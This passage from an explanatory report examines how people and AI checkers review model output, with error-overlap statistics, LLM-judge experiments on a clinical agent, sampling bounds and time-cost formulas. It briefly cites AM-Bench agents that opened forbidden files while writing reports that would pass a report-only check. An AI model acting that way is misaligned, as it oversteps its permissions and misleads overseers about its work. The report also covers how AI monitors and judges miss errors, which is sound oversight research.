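Shared blind spots of this kind are common. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program each went through a million tests. The versions failed together much more often than chance would predict. A 1985 analysis had already given a reason to expect this: some inputs are harder for everyone.

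Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure this overlap before they let a model and a clinician check each other. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15. The clinician is right in 90.5% of all cases, but in only 60 of the 75 that the model gets wrong. Even a clinician who never defers to the model would therefore catch at most 80% of its errors. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases instead of 15.

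Showing that two sets of errors are independent takes a lot of data. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if the overlap could plausibly exceed 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors. At the error rates in their example, even a pair with independent errors would pass that test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals can have experts determine the right answer in 20,000 cases, so most would have to accept a looser limit or use the tool on fewer kinds of case.

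Reviewers can also lose their independence by seeing each other's work, so a second opinion is most useful when the second reviewer hasn't seen the first. Amoei and colleagues note that in the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of 58 sampled cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. Fahn and Li, in an article on AI and incentives at work, point to evidence that people examine a case less carefully once an algorithm has checked it.

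### What AI checkers add

Running more models over the same answers is cheap but has the same problem. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six open-weight models as judges of an AI agent that looks up laboratory results and places orders in simulated patient records. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies of 193 correct runs, planting one error in each copy, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped blood test. A judge's score was the share of faulty runs it flagged minus the share of matching correct runs it flagged.

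The best single judge scored 0.81. Combining all six raised the score only to about 0.85, because they mostly missed the same errors. The information the judges had mattered far more than the number of judges. When given only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not distinguish them from the faulty ones.

Ghafouri also ran a different kind of checker, a program with fixed rules, which helped more. One rule, for example, was that certain orders require a laboratory result first.

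| Planted error | Caught by the rules | Caught by most of the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check | 100% | 95% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
| Misreported clinical value | 70% | 35% |
| All eight kinds | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the judges caught 97% of the errors. The rules alone caught fewer than the judges alone, but the two missed different errors. The experiment can't show how many false alarms the rules would raise, because every correct run Ghafouri used had already passed them.

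When faults are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most warnings false. If one run in 100 is faulty, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be real, because the other 99 runs can each trigger a false alarm. If five runs in 100 are faulty, 63% of its warnings would be real.

An AI checker, like a person, can be careless when it expects few errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs, each with nine figures that it could look up in company filings. In the prompt, a lookup counted as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours. In one test, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the prompt stated this rate correctly, no errors got through. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

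Warning the model to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the figure unverified but checked nothing. Lijo tested only one model and gave it explicit costs, so others may behave differently. Still, it seems wise to keep reassuring claims about the drafter out of a checker's prompt.

### Checking a sample

When checking everything costs too much, a random sample can put a limit on the error rate. The formula that Yang and colleagues use for discovering unlisted requirements also works in reverse. If n outputs contain no errors, the highest error rate, p, that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

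(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

With 300 clean outputs, p is about 1%. Finding a single error in the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

This assumes that the reviewer finds every error in the sample. A reviewer who catches 37% of errors and finds none in 300 outputs has shown only that the error rate is below about 2.7%. It therefore makes sense to check a small sample much more thoroughly than anyone could check the whole output.

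A clean sample also provides almost no protection against rare, severe errors. Suppose one answer in 10,000 would seriously hurt someone. A sample of 300 has a 97% chance of containing no such answer, yet a service that gives a million answers will produce about 100 of them. Drawing more of the sample from dangerous categories helps if someone can name them in advance. For example, a hospital might check every answer that mentions a dose and one in 50 of the rest.

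The limit holds only under the conditions in which the reviewer drew the sample. If the model or prompt changes, or users start asking for something new, the reviewer has to start the count again.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Checking a sample of outputs shows how often the model is wrong. Measuring the share of errors a reviewer catches is harder, because it requires already knowing which outputs are wrong. One solution is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer finds.

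Suppose a manager slips 20 altered answers into a batch and the reviewer catches 14 of them, a catch rate of 70%. If the reviewer also finds 21 genuine errors, the batch probably contained about 21/0.7 = 30, so about nine remain. Because this estimate relies on only 20 altered answers, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%, which would leave between 3 and 25 genuine errors.

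Lavinda recommends pairing each altered case with a verified correct one, so that the test also measures false alarms. In a pilot of six conversations, ChatGPT noticed three of five alterations when asked to evaluate the results. It caught the other two after the user said a teaching assistant had found something wrong. But it also raised speculative objections to the correct case. A checker that finds more errors when told they exist may simply be raising more objections of every kind, and a test without a correct case would not reveal this.

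Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the wrong figures taken from another company, which left the same number in the brief twice. It caught between 44% and 67% of the other kinds. Someone testing how well the professor checks letters should plant a false detail, such as an engineering club, rather than a misspelled name. They also have to remove the planted errors before anyone sends the letters.

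### When a draft plus review saves time

Using a model saves time overall if

P + V + qR + dc < H.

H is the time the job takes by hand. P is the time spent writing the prompt and waiting, V is the time spent reviewing, q is the share of drafts that need repair, and R is the time a repair takes. The last term covers errors that get through, where d is how much more likely such an error is than if the person had done the work alone, and c is the loss it causes, in minutes.

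Suppose the professor needs 60 minutes to write a letter without a model. With a model, the prompt takes 5 minutes and the review 15, and 40% of drafts need another 20 minutes of repairs. The average is 5 + 15 + 8 = 28 minutes, which saves 32 minutes per letter. If the reviewed draft is 2 percentage points more likely to contain a false claim than the professor's own letter, the model is worth using as long as the harm from a false claim is equivalent to losing less than 32/0.02 = 1,600 minutes, or about 27 hours, of the professor's time.

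Skipping the review would raise the time saved from 32 minutes to 55. But if 30% of the unreviewed letters contained a false claim, the limit would fall to 55/0.3 minutes, or about three hours, for each false claim. An invented club that loses the student an interview is surely worse than three lost hours.

Lijo calls this limit the break-even defect cost and calculates it for the consultants who did worse with GPT-4 on the brand strategy case. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, those with GPT-4 took 30.9, and those who also had the prompting overview took 26.2. Given how many more consultants were wrong when they used GPT-4, it saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes to fix. Lijo doubts that many clients would accept that tradeoff.

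### How GDPval counts review

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied similar accounting to longer jobs. It collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and had other experts compare the models' work with a human expert's, without telling them which was which. On the 220 tasks used for timing, an expert took an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to assess a model's version.

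They assumed that the expert reviews the model's draft, uses it if it is better than the human version, and otherwise does the whole task by hand. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of the comparisons, so the average time was

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

which is 1.12 times as fast as working without it.

| Model | Share of comparisons won | Speedup, model's time only | Speedup with review and redoing |
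|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× |

The expert took longer with the fastest model than without it. With these times, using a model's drafts saves time only if they win more than about 28% (113.5/404) of the comparisons.

This method underrates the models in one respect, because it has the expert start again whenever the draft loses, even though GPT-5's losing drafts were most often rated acceptable but weaker than the human version. Lijo calculates that the speedup would be 3.56 if repairs took no time, so the true figure for this way of working is between 1.12 and 3.56.

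In another respect, the method is too generous, because it assumes that the review finds every problem. Patwardhan and colleagues also acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts classified about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic.

Today's models would win far more often. At a win rate of 80%, the same formula gives a speedup of about 2.1. Even with a perfect model that answered instantly, the speedup could not exceed 404/109, or about 3.7, unless the review became faster.

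### The verification burden

People who review a model's output spend mental effort as well as time deciding whether it is accurate and suitable, and they remain responsible for the result. Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), a reprint of an article by the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh in The Conversation, calls this a "verification burden". Feigh cites a paper from a 2026 information systems conference for the term.

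Feigh argues that checking is a different job from writing and no easier. A writer usually knows when a text is finished, but a checker doesn't know whether an error exists, where it might be or what it would look like, so it is hard to know when to stop. Checking can feel like wasted time if it finds nothing, and finding an error starts another round of correcting and rechecking. Feigh cites research in which people became less likely to fix a mistake as the repair became more work.

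The best-known measurement of how AI affects total working time comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. In early 2025, it randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 programming jobs done by 16 experienced developers. The jobs took 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed it had made them faster. Lijo reanalyzed the data and found that total hours rose even more, by 24%, because the jobs with AI varied more in length. With AI, developers also spent 14.9 minutes per job fixing problems that a reviewer had sent back, compared with 9.7 minutes without it.

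That five-minute difference is one of the few direct measurements of rework, but it could be due to chance, and the tools are old. In METR's follow-up in late 2025, returning developers were about 18% faster with AI. Only nine returned, however, and METR warns of selection bias in the developers and tasks included, so neither result is a good estimate for current models. Feigh concedes that the research doesn't show that using AI always adds work.

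Surveys give larger numbers, but these deserve less weight because they rely on people's own estimates, and METR's developers misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points. People Matters reports that workers surveyed by Glean, which sells AI software, spent 6.4 hours a week on "botsitting", which includes giving the tools context and reviewing and correcting their output. Scott's *The Workslop Crisis*, an article on the software company Workday's site, cites a survey by BetterUp and Stanford in which about 40% of US workers had received polished but empty AI content, and each instance took a colleague around two hours to rework.

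*AI Debt*, a preprint on the hidden drawbacks of generative AI, argues that the person who saves time with a model is often not the one who has to check and repair its output. A company that measures only how quickly its staff produce drafts will miss the two hours that somebody else spends on each bad one.

Checking output once, before it spreads, can take much less time than having every reader check it. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-generated study materials at a university, favors having a named tutor check them before release over leaving it to students. If 300 students each spent five minutes checking a handout, they would spend 25 hours in total, and they would know less about the subject than the tutor. The study also recommends logging how long each check takes and what it changes, so that a decline in checking shows up before students see the results.

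Reviewers need enough time to check AI content. Tate and Yang (2026), in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, warn that if expert reviewers resign, more junior colleagues may replace them and approve AI content faster because they trust it more. A dashboard that tracks only speed would show this as an improvement.

### Sending only some checks to people

A Portuguese program for home energy improvements shows how software can take over routine checking. The program received about 80,000 reimbursement claims, averaging 11 documents each, and reviewers had to complete more than 80 checks per claim. Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*, used GPT-4o to extract details such as the invoice amount and the buyer's name. Software then compared these details with what the applicant had entered. It marked matching items as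 needing no verification and flagged the rest for a reviewer.

In a test of about 7,000 checks on 200 claims, 76% of the checks did not need a person. That figure includes results that were obviously wrong, such as those with a misplaced digit. Overall, 88% of the outputs were accurate, and most of the remaining errors were minor or easy to recognize.

Reviewers' productivity rose by 20.1%, much less than one might expect from the 76%. Comparing fields is only part of evaluating a claim, and some reviewers lost confidence in the tool after seeing it make small mistakes. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, which is encouraging, but this only compares before and after, with no control group working without AI.

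The items marked as safe carry most of the risk, since reviewers are least likely to look at them. Marques and colleagues found few cases in which the system had overlooked a real discrepancy. But a fault that never appeared in a random sample of 200 claims could affect up to 1.5% of all 80,000, or 1,200 claims. Reviewers could guard against this with little work by continuing to check a few "safe" items at random.

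### When light review is enough

By the break-even condition, a quick look should be enough when an error would do little harm, because the term dc is then small. The title of an internal memo, for example, doesn't justify ten minutes of checking. The same is true if the user can easily undo the result. An agent that renames files and keeps a record of the old names needs less supervision than one that deletes them.

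People can also review less when a reliable test takes little effort to run. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes checking as the new bottleneck in much office work, but less of a burden in software engineering, where automated tests do much of the checking. But a test can detect only the problems it checks for. The agents in AM-Bench that opened forbidden files produced reports that would have passed any check of the report alone.

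Mathematics offers the most reliable test. In October 2026, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that month and withdrawn three the next day over a sign error. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

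Lean, the program that checks such code, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones. For these papers, a mathematician only has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one the paper describes, which usually means reading a few definitions and the theorem's statement instead of the whole proof. The other 55%, about 400 papers, still need a reader who can follow the proof.

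No tool can check a reference letter the way Lean checks a proof. The student's record comes closest, but it can confirm only facts such as participation in the engineering club, not whether "diligent" is a fair description.

### Whether better models need less review

If a model is wrong less often, it seems natural to check it less. Lijo's model of checking supports this, with a twist. Suppose an error takes an average of 5 minutes to find if there is one, 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. Each minute of checking has a one-in-five chance of finding an error that is there, and finding it saves 590 minutes. Another minute is therefore worth spending only while the chance that an error remains is above

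5/590 ≈ 0.85%.

The right place to stop is the same for every model. A better one just gets there sooner.

| Model's error rate | Best time to spend checking | Errors that still get through |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.1% | none | 0.1% |

Until the model is good enough that users stop checking its answers, improving it saves them time but doesn't reduce the errors that reach other people. Making answers easier to check reduces those errors. If finding an error took one minute instead of five, the stopping point would fall to about 0.17%. The calculation assumes that looking longer always helps, but by less and less, and that the user knows the model's error rate.

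The second assumption is the weak one. A person who believes the model is ten times as reliable as it is will check too little and, in Lijo's example, lose 33.5 minutes per task once the extra errors are counted, compared with only 7 minutes for someone who believes it is ten times less reliable than it is. These figures apply while the model is wrong often enough to need checking, but they suggest that when in doubt it is better to check too much.

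Rare errors are harder to catch because people stop looking for them. This is the usual objection to lighter review, but it doesn't cancel out the benefit of a better model. If 5 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the reviewer catches none, 5 errors remain, compared with about 32 if 50 are wrong and the reviewer catches 37%.

The objection is stronger for severe errors. People give a more capable model more important work, so each error may do more harm, and the more harm an error does, the lower the error rate must be before it makes sense to stop checking. If an error wasted 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the stopping point would fall from 0.85% to about 0.08%. It takes about 350 error-free outputs to show that a model meets the 0.85% threshold and about 3,600 to show that it meets the 0.08% threshold.

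In one case from Lijo's experiment, the review was unnecessary. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 140 financial briefs without an error. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had no information about this record, checked every line of 20 of them and corrected nothing. Using both models cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone. By the sampling rule, 140 briefs without an error put Haiku's error rate below about 2.1%. At the prices in the prompt, a full check was worthwhile only if the rate was above 4.5%. Lijo could conclude that the review wasn't needed only after checking all 140 briefs.
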